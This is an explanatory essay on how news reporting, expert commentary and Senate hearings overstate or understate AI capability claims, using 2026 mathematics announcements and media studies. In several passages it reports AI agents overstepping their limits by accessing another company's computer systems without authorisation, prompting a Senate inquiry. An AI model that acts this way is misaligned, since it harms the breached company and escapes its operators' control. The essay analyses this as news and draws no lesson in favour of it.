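# How Journalists and Expert Commentators Calibrate Public Claims about AI Breakthroughs

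## How a laboratory result becomes a headline

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build and test their most capable systems in private. They choose which results to announce and how much of the evidence to release. Almost everyone else, including legislators, hears about those results secondhand, through news stories, experts whom reporters interview and posts on social media. A *capability claim* is a public statement about what an AI system did or can do, for example that it proved a theorem or broke into a computer network. Each person who passes on such a claim can overstate or understate the evidence for it.

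Coverage of AI grew rapidly in 2023 and overtook that of other big technology stories such as cryptocurrency, according to Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. By the autumn of 2026, reporters were writing about AI proofs of mathematical problems that had been open for generations, and US senators were questioning witnesses about AI agents (programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision) that had got into another company's computers.

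### Overclaims, underclaims and calibration

An *overclaim* is a claim stronger than the evidence available when the speaker made it. An *underclaim* makes an AI system look less capable than the evidence at the time showed. The word "underclaiming" comes from *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021). Bowman noticed that researchers wary of hype were citing the failures of older, weaker language software as if they applied to current versions. Bowman added that people usually overclaim about their own work and underclaim about other people's.

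Both definitions judge a claim by the evidence available to the speaker at the time. Somebody who announces a discovery on Monday with nothing to back it has overclaimed, even if the proof turns up on Friday. A sceptic who says on Monday that nobody outside the company has seen any evidence has not underclaimed if that was true then, but repeating the remark on Saturday, after the proof is out, would be an underclaim. A laboratory researcher who has the proof can fairly sound more certain than a reporter who has only listened to a phone call.

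*Calibration* is the match between how confident a speaker sounds and how often claims made with that confidence prove true, so judging it takes many claims. A commentator who calls twenty results "almost certain" is well calibrated if nineteen hold up and overconfident if twelve do. Reporters rarely print percentages, so confidence in a news story mostly shows in its *hedges*, words or phrases that mark uncertainty, such as "may" or "says it has".

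An *interested source* is a speaker who gains or loses money, standing or influence if people believe the claim. Company staff are the obvious example, and *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, an older checklist drawn from more than 50 articles in five publications, lists quoting a company's own researchers as neutral parties as a pitfall. A rival's employee is also an interested source, as is an academic whose reputation depends on arguing that AI is limited. A source's interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

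That other evidence is best when it comes from an *independent check*, a test of the claim by people who neither made it nor depend on those who did. In mathematics, such checks have become easy because of *Lean*, software that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Once a company publishes the Lean file, anyone can run it.

### From rumour to headline

A result can pass through eight steps between the laboratory and the legislature, though in many stories some steps are missing or out of order.

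| Step | Who acts | Time they have | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour or leak | Colleagues, rivals, acquaintances | No deadline | Hearsay |
| Staff post | An employee, on a personal account or site | As long as the employee likes | Usually the result itself |
| Announcement or press briefing | Researchers, executives, press officers | Days or more, up to a date they choose | Everything, failed attempts included |
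| First news report | A reporter and an editor | Hours | The announcement, the call, any published files |
| Quoted expert | An outside scientist | Minutes to a day or two | Sometimes the paper, sometimes only the reporter's description |
| Headline | An editor, often not the reporter | Minutes | The finished story |
| Repetition | Other outlets, social media users | Minutes to days | Earlier stories |
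| Use by officials | Legislators, their staff, regulators | Weeks or months | Press coverage, testimony, documents they request |

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement of September 2026 went through most of this process in eight days. The problem is whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

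On Tuesday 1 September, OpenAI staff heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in response they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones, according to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The model's agents reached a proof on Saturday, after about 88 hours. Writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The rumour seems to have concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. On the following Monday night, the pair announced a result on the Euler equations, which mathematicians regard as a step towards Navier–Stokes, Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. If the rumour was about their work, it exaggerated the result before any journalist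 had written about it.

A staff post gives readers a little more information, though they see only what the employee links to and cannot easily tell whether the company endorses it. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on a personal website on 20 November 2026. Yates (2026) commented the same day in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, and Euronews published *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) three days later.

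A company that makes a formal announcement has the most evidence and the most control over timing. OpenAI announced its result on Tuesday 8 September with a press call and *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a web page that links to the written proof and the Lean file. Some mathematicians dislike this method even when the result is sound. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) complains that press releases and blog posts announce new results on "market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate them. Universities also advertise. Cutts (2026), in *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?*, describes university press releases as ads written as news stories, and notes that scientists have considerable control over a press release about their work but none over what a newspaper prints.

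Reporters then have hours to write the story. The news site Axios published *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) at 16:32 UTC on the day of the announcement and a revised version at 21:27. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow that even a day's delay can hurt a story, and that outlets seldom check later whether a product worked.

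The evidence can change within those hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026) reported that OpenAI had described its result on a call but had not published the proof as of that Tuesday. OpenAI's page with the proof is dated the same Tuesday. The call probably came first, in which case the headline was fair when the reporter wrote it and out of date by the evening.

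Reporters ask outside experts about results they cannot judge themselves. Diego Córdoba, who with a colleague developed the approach that the AI used, told Howlett on the day, "If it's done, that will be a big surprise for us." Science media centres help reporters find such experts. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026) describes a press event the Spanish centre held in September 2026, where three AI specialists discussed how much of the talk of AI catastrophe is science and how much is marketing.

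Experts with a day or two to think do not necessarily use more measured language. OpenAI released several hundred AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026. On 8 October, the New York Times quoted a mathematician who thought a human with the same achievement would win "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. The Straits Times reprinted the story on 10 October as *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Strong language is not automatically an overclaim. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release item by item in *On mass-produced math* and also put at least three of the results at Fields Medal level.

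Headlines about the same event can differ a good deal. On the evening of the Navier–Stokes announcement, *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (Chivers, 2026) presented the proof as found, while The Next Web reported that nobody had seen it. Howlett's headline uses the word "claims", but the story's opening sentence states flatly that someone has solved the problem.

Other outlets then rewrite what the early ones published. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, in India's Free Press Journal, combined a hedge and a boast in a single line. Rewriting can also improve a story, as when The Next Web credited Axios for the news and added its own list of what outsiders could and could not check that day. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic described to Straight Arrow a "swarming effect", in which journalists come to feel that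 the whole world is discussing a subject because their own feeds are.

Officials have more time than anyone else outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, without authorisation. By 10 September Senator Josh Hawley was investigating, and *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that he used recent public warnings about existential risk from AI to support the inquiry. Lawmakers from both parties sent the company questions, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026). A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify, so extra time does not guarantee that officials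 get the information the company has.

### Five questions to ask of a claim

Any claim about an AI capability raises five questions: whether the result is correct, whether it is new, how much the AI did without people, how hard or important the problem was, and whether the ability carries over to other tasks. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, divides the evidence more finely and warns against letting one outcome stand in for the rest.

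Software can now check very well whether a proof is correct, at least in mathematics. A proof that passes Lean is correct, but readers still need to check exactly what it proves. Jiang and colleagues point out that one of OpenAI's October results concerns a narrower statement than the full Riemann hypothesis, so a reader who remembers only "proof" and "Riemann" may think the hypothesis itself was proved. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results in that release. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

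Checking whether a result is new requires a search of the literature. An online catalogue lists more than 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 located published solutions to ten that the catalogue had not marked as known. For another problem in the catalogue, number 728, an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), some people mistakenly believed that the AI had built on a person's mathematical observation, and the mathematician Terence Tao helped to correct this by vouching that it had worked autonomously. A forum participant known as KoishiChan, who had a strong record of finding earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, then searched the literature and found none. The Lean check addressed whether the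 proof was correct, the search whether it was new, and Tao's word whether the AI had worked autonomously, so none of them could have replaced the others.

The AI usually does only part of the work. A person may have chosen the problem, supplied the definitions, picked among half-finished attempts or corrected mistakes. Jiang and colleagues would record each of these interventions instead of labelling the work "human" or "AI". King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes an assistant that works under close human direction from an "AI Scientist", which forms hypotheses, tests them and revises them "with a specified degree of autonomy".

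People still have to judge how hard the problem was. A problem may stay open for fifty years because everyone who tried to solve it failed, or because hardly anyone tried.

Announcements usually give the least help in judging whether a result will carry over to other problems, because they report successes. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October model produced some result on 372 of about 4,000 problems, roughly 9%, and OpenAI counted 63% of those 372 as full solutions. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. Even a high success rate in mathematics would not show what the system can do in other fields, and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* objects to treating particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a product's general reasoning.

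Suppose a newspaper runs the headline "AI working alone cracks 50-year-old geometry problem that stumped the world's best minds", and that Lean has checked the proof and a literature search has found no earlier one. The headline is right that the AI cracked the problem. But "working alone" is an overclaim if two mathematicians picked the method and threw out thirty failed attempts, and "the world's best minds" is an overclaim if only a handful of people had ever worked on the question. A critic who hears about the two mathematicians and dismisses the whole story as hype has underclaimed, because the proof still holds. Neither the headline nor the dismissal shows what the system can do outside geometry.

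### When the news bears on safety

Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. *Alignment-relevant capability news* is news about abilities that affect whether people can keep AI systems safe and under control, such as acting autonomously, deceiving, hacking or doing AI research. A theorem about fluids does not qualify, but the fact that roughly 10,000 agents worked on it at once for 88 hours does, because it concerns how long and at what scale AI systems can pursue a goal with little human help. For this kind of news, the questions about autonomy and carry-over tend to matter more than the question about novelty. For example, if an AI breaks into a hospital's network, it makes little difference to the hospital whether the method was original.

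Overclaims and underclaims both cause problems for legislators. An overclaim can lead to rules for abilities that do not exist, or persuade a ministry to rely on a system that does not work. Bowman counts reckless deployment in high-stakes settings among the harms of hype. A false alarm also makes later, accurate warnings less credible. An underclaim leaves the law unprepared for abilities that AI systems already have. Bowman adds that people who have watched a system do its job will stop listening to a researcher who insists that it cannot, even when the researcher is right about the harm it does.

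At the September hearing, Hawley suggested making developers liable for the damage their systems cause. Liu quoted the senator as saying, "if you break it, you pay for it". There were also arguments that day about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead. Both debates depend on claims about what AI can do. Liability depends largely on how far the agents acted without human direction. If reporters overstate this, the people who set the agents up may escape blame they deserve. If reporters understate it, legislators may write a law that assumes a human was at fault when none was.

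## Why public claims drift from the evidence

A public claim can end up far from the evidence without anybody lying. People usually call this hype, a word with two easily confused meanings.

The philosopher Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, defines hype as inappropriate exaggeration of the benefits of a science or technology, or of the evidence for them, and calls the pessimistic version "alarmism". Both can occur without a false statement, since leaving out context can be enough. Whether an exaggeration is inappropriate depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found that BPA, a chemical in plastics, damaged the eggs of mice. Because baby bottles contained BPA, Hunt warned the public on limited evidence, and the industry called this alarmist. Intemann thinks one could reasonably ask for less evidence when the possible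 victims are children. The same reasoning can justify warnings about AI, but it doesn't justify sounding certain. Someone who thinks a danger is 10% likely can say so and still ask for action.

Scholars of technology also use "hype" for expectations that change what people do now, whether or not they are exaggerated. Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025), in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, give the example of a news organisation that expects AI to write articles soon and therefore hires technologists instead of reporters. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that hype drives investment, and that the power to create it is unevenly distributed. Such hype can help fulfil its own promises by attracting money for the research they depend on.

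### Which experts reach print

Suppose a reporter asks five experts how likely it is that an AI system will run a small company without help within two years. They answer 10%, 30%, 40%, 45% and 75%, an average of 40%. The story has room for one quotation. If the reporter wants a vivid one, readers may get the optimist's 75%, which is 35 points above the average, or the sceptic's 10%, which is 30 points below it, even though nobody has said anything dishonest.

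Quoting both extremes brings the average back to about 42%, but it makes the field look evenly split, even though three of the five experts are within 15 points of one another. Calling more experts doesn't help if the reporter still prints only the most striking answer. When opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the highest of five answers averages 83% and the highest of twenty averages 95%.

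Some evidence suggests that selection works this way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began running forecasting tournaments in the 1980s, told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that the media flock to confident pundits with a powerful story, and that these pundits forecast worse on average than duller ones. When political experts were 90% confident of an event, it happened about 70% of the time. The link with fame is modest. In *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2006), "balanced" thinkers were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one) and less in the limelight (0.28), but balanced thinking accounted for only about 8% of the variation in prominence. Tetlock also thinks causation runs both ways, since overconfident people may seek attention.

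The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted news mentions, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited academic AI researchers in each of Britain and the United States. The ten most mentioned in each country received 77% of all mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, and more than half of the researchers had none. Citations by other scientists did not predict mentions. Journalists told the institute that they go back to people who speak well and answer quickly. This shows that reporters choose from a very small group, but the study did not measure whether that group held more extreme views.

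In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed survey answers from 4,260 researchers, collected in the summer of 2024. When asked for their biggest worry about AI, 3% named existential risk, which the survey team contrasts with its prominence in the media and policy. But a researcher can think catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about misinformation this year, so the 3% doesn't measure how many take the risk seriously. The answers also predate the events of 2026, and only about 4% of the people invited were included in the analysis.

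### How much an announcement proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. If a company would announce a breakthrough almost regardless of whether it had made one, the ratio is close to 1. The figures below are invented to illustrate how much the source matters.

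| Evidence | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance of it if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after, starting at 50% | Belief after, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement by a company that would have made it anyway | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% | 6% |
| Announcement by a company that seldom overstates | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% | 33% |
| Good result in an outside test | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 32% |
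| Released proof that passes Lean | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 99.9% | 98% |

The 0.1% in the last row allows for a file that proves a different theorem from the one announced, a file that assumes a step it should have proved, or a rare bug in Lean itself.

The table does not support discounting every company's claims equally. A company whose last twenty announcements held up belongs in the second row, where an announcement is about as strong evidence as an outside test. Even in the worst case the ratio stays above 1, so an announcement from a source with a stake in the claim is at least weak evidence for it.

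Missing evidence is also a reason for doubt, but only once there has been time to produce it. If a company that has a proof publishes it within a week nine times out of ten, a week of silence lowers a 54% belief that the proof exists to about 11%. On the first afternoon, silence is likely whether or not the company has a proof, so it should barely change that belief. That is why "nobody has seen the proof" was a true but weak reason for doubt on the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result.

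Sources with a stake in AI seem to affect coverage. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded AI stories in three leading American dailies and found a more positive tone where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools, although coverage overall was cautious. In the Reuters Institute data, the 16% of scholars with industry ties received 65% of the mentions. The institute suggests this is because companies have large publicity departments and hire academics who are already prominent. A positive tone can be accurate, though, and neither study checked whether the claims came true.

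### Understating what AI can do

Bowman named several habits that make language software look weaker than it is.

Public claims can drift from the evidence when writers cite the failures of outdated systems. In 2017 researchers altered the passages in a reading test in a way that did not fool people. The best system of that year scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the altered one. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the altered version, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described the technology in general. Bowman sampled ten 2021 conference papers that analysed language models. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and half studied only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a later model of similar design scored 96%.

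Another habit is to draw practical conclusions from a philosophical point. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts the argument on that definition but points out that it does not support predictions about how well such a system will translate or answer questions. Other authors cited it as support for such predictions.

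Some tests are made up of questions that a particular system got wrong. That system is guaranteed a low score on such a test, and similar systems are likely to score low too. In principle, people could use the same method to build a test on which a careful human scores zero.

Bowman thinks these habits harm safety work whether or not catastrophe is likely. To prepare for a real danger, researchers need to know what current systems can do, and they must admit progress to persuade others to prepare. If the danger is imaginary, the people best placed to correct the mistake are researchers whom others trust to describe AI's limits. Bowman therefore proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was set up to trick it. The rule covers only failures because developers carry successes over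 to new models and try to remove failures.

In 2021, Bowman could recommend rerunning an analysis on a newer model because the newer models worked almost identically to the older ones. But OpenAI proved its Navier–Stokes result with a model it had not released, so outsiders who test the best public system may be testing something weaker than the system in the news. The dangers that Bowman called speculative now include a real case, a break-in by AI agents that was the subject of a Senate hearing. The terms "overclaiming" and "underclaiming" have also spread beyond computer science. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) applies them to AI in democratic debate, arguing that overclaiming creates unrealistic expectations and underclaiming wastes opportunities.

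### Words with two meanings

Some of the drift comes from vocabulary. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings, and it becomes *strategic* when speakers benefit from two of those meanings at once. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) introduces the term *glosslighting*, from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technical term in a way that evokes its familiar meaning while being able to fall back on the narrow definition if anyone objects.

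Examples from LaCroix and colleagues include the 2022 paper that popularised "chain of thought", the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title stated that the method "Elicits Reasoning". "Agent" is a more consequential example. To an engineer it can mean a program that calls a model in a loop until it meets a stopping condition. In ordinary language an agent has intentions and may deserve blame, which matters when senators are deciding who should pay for damage. LaCroix and colleagues think it is enough that the misunderstanding is predictable and that the institutions involved reward it, even if nobody intends to deceive.

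Placani (2024) argues in *Anthropomorphism in AI* that attributing human traits to AI is itself part of hype, citing a New York Times article that called the chess program AlphaZero "wiser" than its rival. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews similar worries, including a warning that talk of a model's "reasoning" has led even experts to overestimate the model. It concedes that the proposed replacements for such language are metaphors too.

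Placani's argument holds only if current systems lack the traits in question. If a system does make and revise plans, "it planned" is accurate, not hype. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that have to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, defends the vocabulary on practical grounds. Someone who attributes a goal to an agent after the first half of a run can predict the second half far better than someone who does not, without taking a view on what the agent experiences. "The agent tried to get into the server, failed and looked for another way" is shorter than any account of repeated model calls, and gives a legislator a better idea of what might happen next. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) goes further and treats it as reasonable to attribute mental states to language models unless there is a specific reason not to.

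The word "deceive" needs more care. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) requires both that the system mislead somebody and that it represent the truth accurately at the time. If nobody has established that the system represented the truth accurately, a reporter can write that it gave a false answer.

Sceptics can also imply a broad claim and retreat to a narrow one. "It only predicts the next word" is defensible as a description of how a language model produces text, but many readers will take it to mean that the model can't do anything difficult. People misused Bender and Koller's argument about meaning in a similar way, citing it in ways that gave a broad impression when the original used a narrow definition.

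### What sceptics stand to gain

Lewis and colleagues suggest that people in journalism can gain status by embracing a fashionable technology or by rejecting it, since rejection can protect their authority over their own field. Similarly, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the media find "boomsters" and "doomsters" equally attractive if they have one big idea and no doubts about it. A commentator known for debunking hype also has an audience that expects them to keep doing it.

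Fear of looking gullible can distort even a careful commentator's statements. Suppose a commentator expects endorsing a false claim to hurt four times as much as doubting a true one. A 20% chance of the larger embarrassment balances an 80% chance of the smaller one, so the commentator will endorse only claims that are more than 80% likely. They will publicly doubt claims that are 70% likely, though about seven in ten of those will turn out to be true. Patricia Hunt also let the harm from being wrong determine how much evidence she required, but she was considering harm to babies. The commentator is protecting their own reputation, which doesn't help the reader. A critic who calls every announcement hype is as uninformative as a company that announces everything, because neither one's statements depend on the evidence.

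There is little direct evidence for these motives. Lewis and colleagues offer a framework but no measurements, and Bowman documents underclaims without showing why people made them. Bowman suggests a more innocent explanation, that impressive test scores had led to disappointment so often that it was rational to distrust new ones. If so, the doubts should fade as announcements hold up, whereas doubts that serve a reputation should last longer.

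### Which arguments can be tested

Each argument has a version that could turn out to be wrong.

| Argument | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Quoted experts give more extreme answers than a random sample of their field to the same question | The two groups answer alike |
| Interested sources | Company claims fail more often than equally confident claims from outsiders | Both hold up equally often |
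| Underclaiming | Statements about what AI cannot do often rely on systems well behind the best of their time | They usually rely on current systems |
| Ambiguous words | Readers told that a system "reasons" overestimate it on new tasks more than readers given a mechanical description | The human vocabulary leads to better predictions |
| Sceptics' incentives | Commentators express more doubt in public than in anonymous forecasts | Their public and anonymous views match |

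The broadest theories of hype are harder to test. LaCroix and colleagues argue that utopian promises and warnings of catastrophe both serve to generate hype and raise capital. If optimistic and frightening coverage both count as evidence for this theory, the tone of coverage can't refute it.

Intemann argues that if a technology's benefits are larger or more likely than its risks, an accurate news story will give the benefits more space. Many studies nonetheless count how often stories mention each and treat a surplus of benefits as a sign of hype.

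## What studies of news coverage and legislative hearings find

Counting benefits and risks in news stories is a form of *content analysis*, in which researchers write fixed rules for what to look for, apply them to many texts and count the results. Usually two or more people apply the rules to some of the same texts separately, to check that the counts don't depend on one reader's judgment. Some researchers who have studied AI news this way describe the coverage as uncritical and led by industry, while others find it cautious, at least in leading newspapers.

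### The case that industry leads the coverage

The best-known evidence of industry's influence on AI coverage is now old. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI stories in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned a company's product, announcement or initiative, and the products ranged from smartphones to running shoes. People from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, made up 33% of the sources, and academics made up 17%. Industry supplied about six times as many sources as government. The Oxford Martin School's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), gave the 33% as a share of articles instead of sources.

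Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, generalised from this and similar work in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, arguing that reporters often take claims about what AI can do at face value. The essay also relies on a Canadian study that found few critical voices, and on a review of 30 published studies that found mostly positive coverage with an economic slant. Nielsen acknowledged that these studies generally predate the boom in generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). Felix Simon, another researcher, has since made the same complaint to Straight Arrow about reporters taking claims at face value.

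The share of industry sources shows who gets quoted but not whether reporters believed them, since a reporter can quote a chief executive and then explain why the claim is doubtful. Brennen and colleagues also read the articles closely and found that journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem in question. Reuters Institute interviews with British technology reporters suggest one reason. Some denied writing stories from press releases, but others said they did so regularly, and some admitted reusing quotations gathered by other outlets. One interview with an executive can therefore be used as a source in many articles.

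### The case that leading newspapers are cautious

Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles that featured AI in the title or first paragraph. The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published them between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students coded 40 features of the articles. Their agreement was generally above 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows which articles gave more prominence to AI's drawbacks and which to its benefits.

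| Group of articles | Number | Mostly costs | Neither | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 48 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 43% | 18% | 38% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27% | 15% | 58% |
| Quoting only people invested in the AI product | 52 | 21% | 8% | 71% |
| Quoting invested people and others | 115 | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| Quoting only others, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 17% | 12% |
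| All | 208 | 37% | 17% | 46% |

Benefits led overall, so the description "cautious" is based mainly on the articles' language. Most articles contained neither grandiose promises nor complaints that AI had disappointed, and the complaints were more common than the promises. The promises were often a sentence or two linked to someone in the industry. The lead for benefits depends on the sample, since almost half the articles came from The Wall Street Journal. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42% to 40%.

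The gap between 71% and 12% is the largest in the table, but it doesn't prove that quoting developers makes a story more positive, because the kind of story could explain both the sources and the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally talk to the people who made the product, while one covering biased police software may have nobody from the company to quote. Reporters can also supply criticism themselves. Among stories that quoted only invested people, 38% of those in The New York Times emphasised costs, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal. Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers as invested if they were building the system in question, which is a better rule than sorting sources into "industry" and "academia".

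João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that the newspapers did not simply amplify hype but also described struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens. Reporters at all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The recurring idea was "open-ended technological inevitability", meaning that AI will certainly change society but nobody knows how. Magalhães thinks this serves the big technology companies, because readers hear little from people who want to resist the technology. His objection is to what the newspapers left out, so a reporter who thought AI's spread was unavoidable could still have been right.

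*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 12 English-language newspapers and broadcasters in four regions, including the three American dailies. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled 8,924 articles about AI from January 2022 to September 2024 by tone and by the moral of the story. The models labelled 33% of North American articles as negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. The study's coefficients imply that about 25% of the North American articles were positive.

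Piper and Pearman attribute much of this to a gloomy press rather than a special fear of AI. They added 4,000 articles that mentioned AI without being about it, and the North American ones were even more negative, at 41%. North American AI stories were 15 percentage points more likely than others to carry a cautionary moral, but only 5 points more likely after the researchers controlled for tone. The 41% may not be a clean measure of North American news in general, because the printed instructions to the models are about how a story represents AI, not how gloomy it is. The models may have judged the 4,000 added articles the same way.

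### Outlets, years or coding

Differences between outlets explain part of the disagreement. The Wall Street Journal emphasised benefits twice as often as The Washington Post in the same year. Brennen and colleagues found that right-leaning British outlets concentrated on economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones concentrated on ethics and discrimination. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports a similar left–right split in the United States and finds that the risks the press stresses differ across six countries. The claim that elite coverage is cautious may therefore fit The New York Times and The Washington Post better than the press as a whole. *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence* rated ten articles each from Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Of the 40 articles, it rated 28 as positive and 16 as offering no balance of perspectives.

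The year of publication also matters, but not in a consistent direction. Many of the studies behind Nielsen's argument predate ChatGPT, but so do the articles in which Vicsek and colleagues found more disappointment than hype. Comparing their 46% to 37% in favour of benefits with the later labels from Piper and Pearman suggests that the American press became more negative after ChatGPT's launch. But the two studies used different coders and rules and slightly different newspapers, so the shift could be partly an artefact. The Chilean press apparently became more positive. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* covers 1,466 news items from before and after the launch, and its subtitle summarises the change as "From concern to optimism".

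Studies of the same newspaper can reach opposite conclusions when they judge coverage by different criteria. Ranieri, in *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, read 104 articles from O Globo and Folha de S.Paulo and judged the coverage superficial and uncritical, with little diversity of opinion. Magalhães and Smit also studied Folha and found critical, conflict-filled reporting. The two studies may have covered different articles, but they also used different criteria. Ranieri wanted stories that encouraged debate, and a newspaper can report a quarrel between governments and companies without encouraging debate.

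Vicsek and colleagues treat stories about everyday uses of AI as a sign of restraint. *AI in the German Media* (2026) questions this, finding that stories about particular local uses appear amid constant talk of AI as a promising technology and a global race. It concludes that the stories are "not a panacea against hype".

The British and American studies measured industry's presence in news coverage differently. The British study counted sources, a third of which came from industry. The American study counted articles, and 155 of 208 (75%) quoted somebody who worked for a company or business. If an article quotes an executive, a professor and a minister, the British method records one industry source in three, while the American method records one article with a company source. The gap between the two figures therefore does not show that industry's influence doubled.

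The two sides are therefore partly describing different things. A company often prompts a story and provides at least one of its sources, but the reporter may still be sceptical. Of the 155 American articles with a company source, 30% gave more prominence to costs. Nielsen has good evidence about who sets the agenda, and Vicsek and colleagues about tone in three newspapers. Neither has tested whether reporters believe too much, which is the claim that matters most for calibration.

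### The Senate's AI hearings

Researchers can use legislative hearings to study a later step, in which officials repeat what they have heard. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages, mostly about three lines long, into themes. This thematic analysis resembles content analysis but relies more on the reader's judgement, and this study had only one reader.

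Leach identifies three "(mis)understandings" that industry witnesses often put forward and senators accepted: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead because they carry American values.

The first is the only one about what AI can do, and it gives the clearest example of a lost hedge. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, overclaimed by including curing cancer among the "enormously productive uses" that he said already existed. Leach writes that senators often dropped qualifications in this way but does not count how often they dropped or kept them.

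Academics also made large claims. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion if somebody succeeded in building it.

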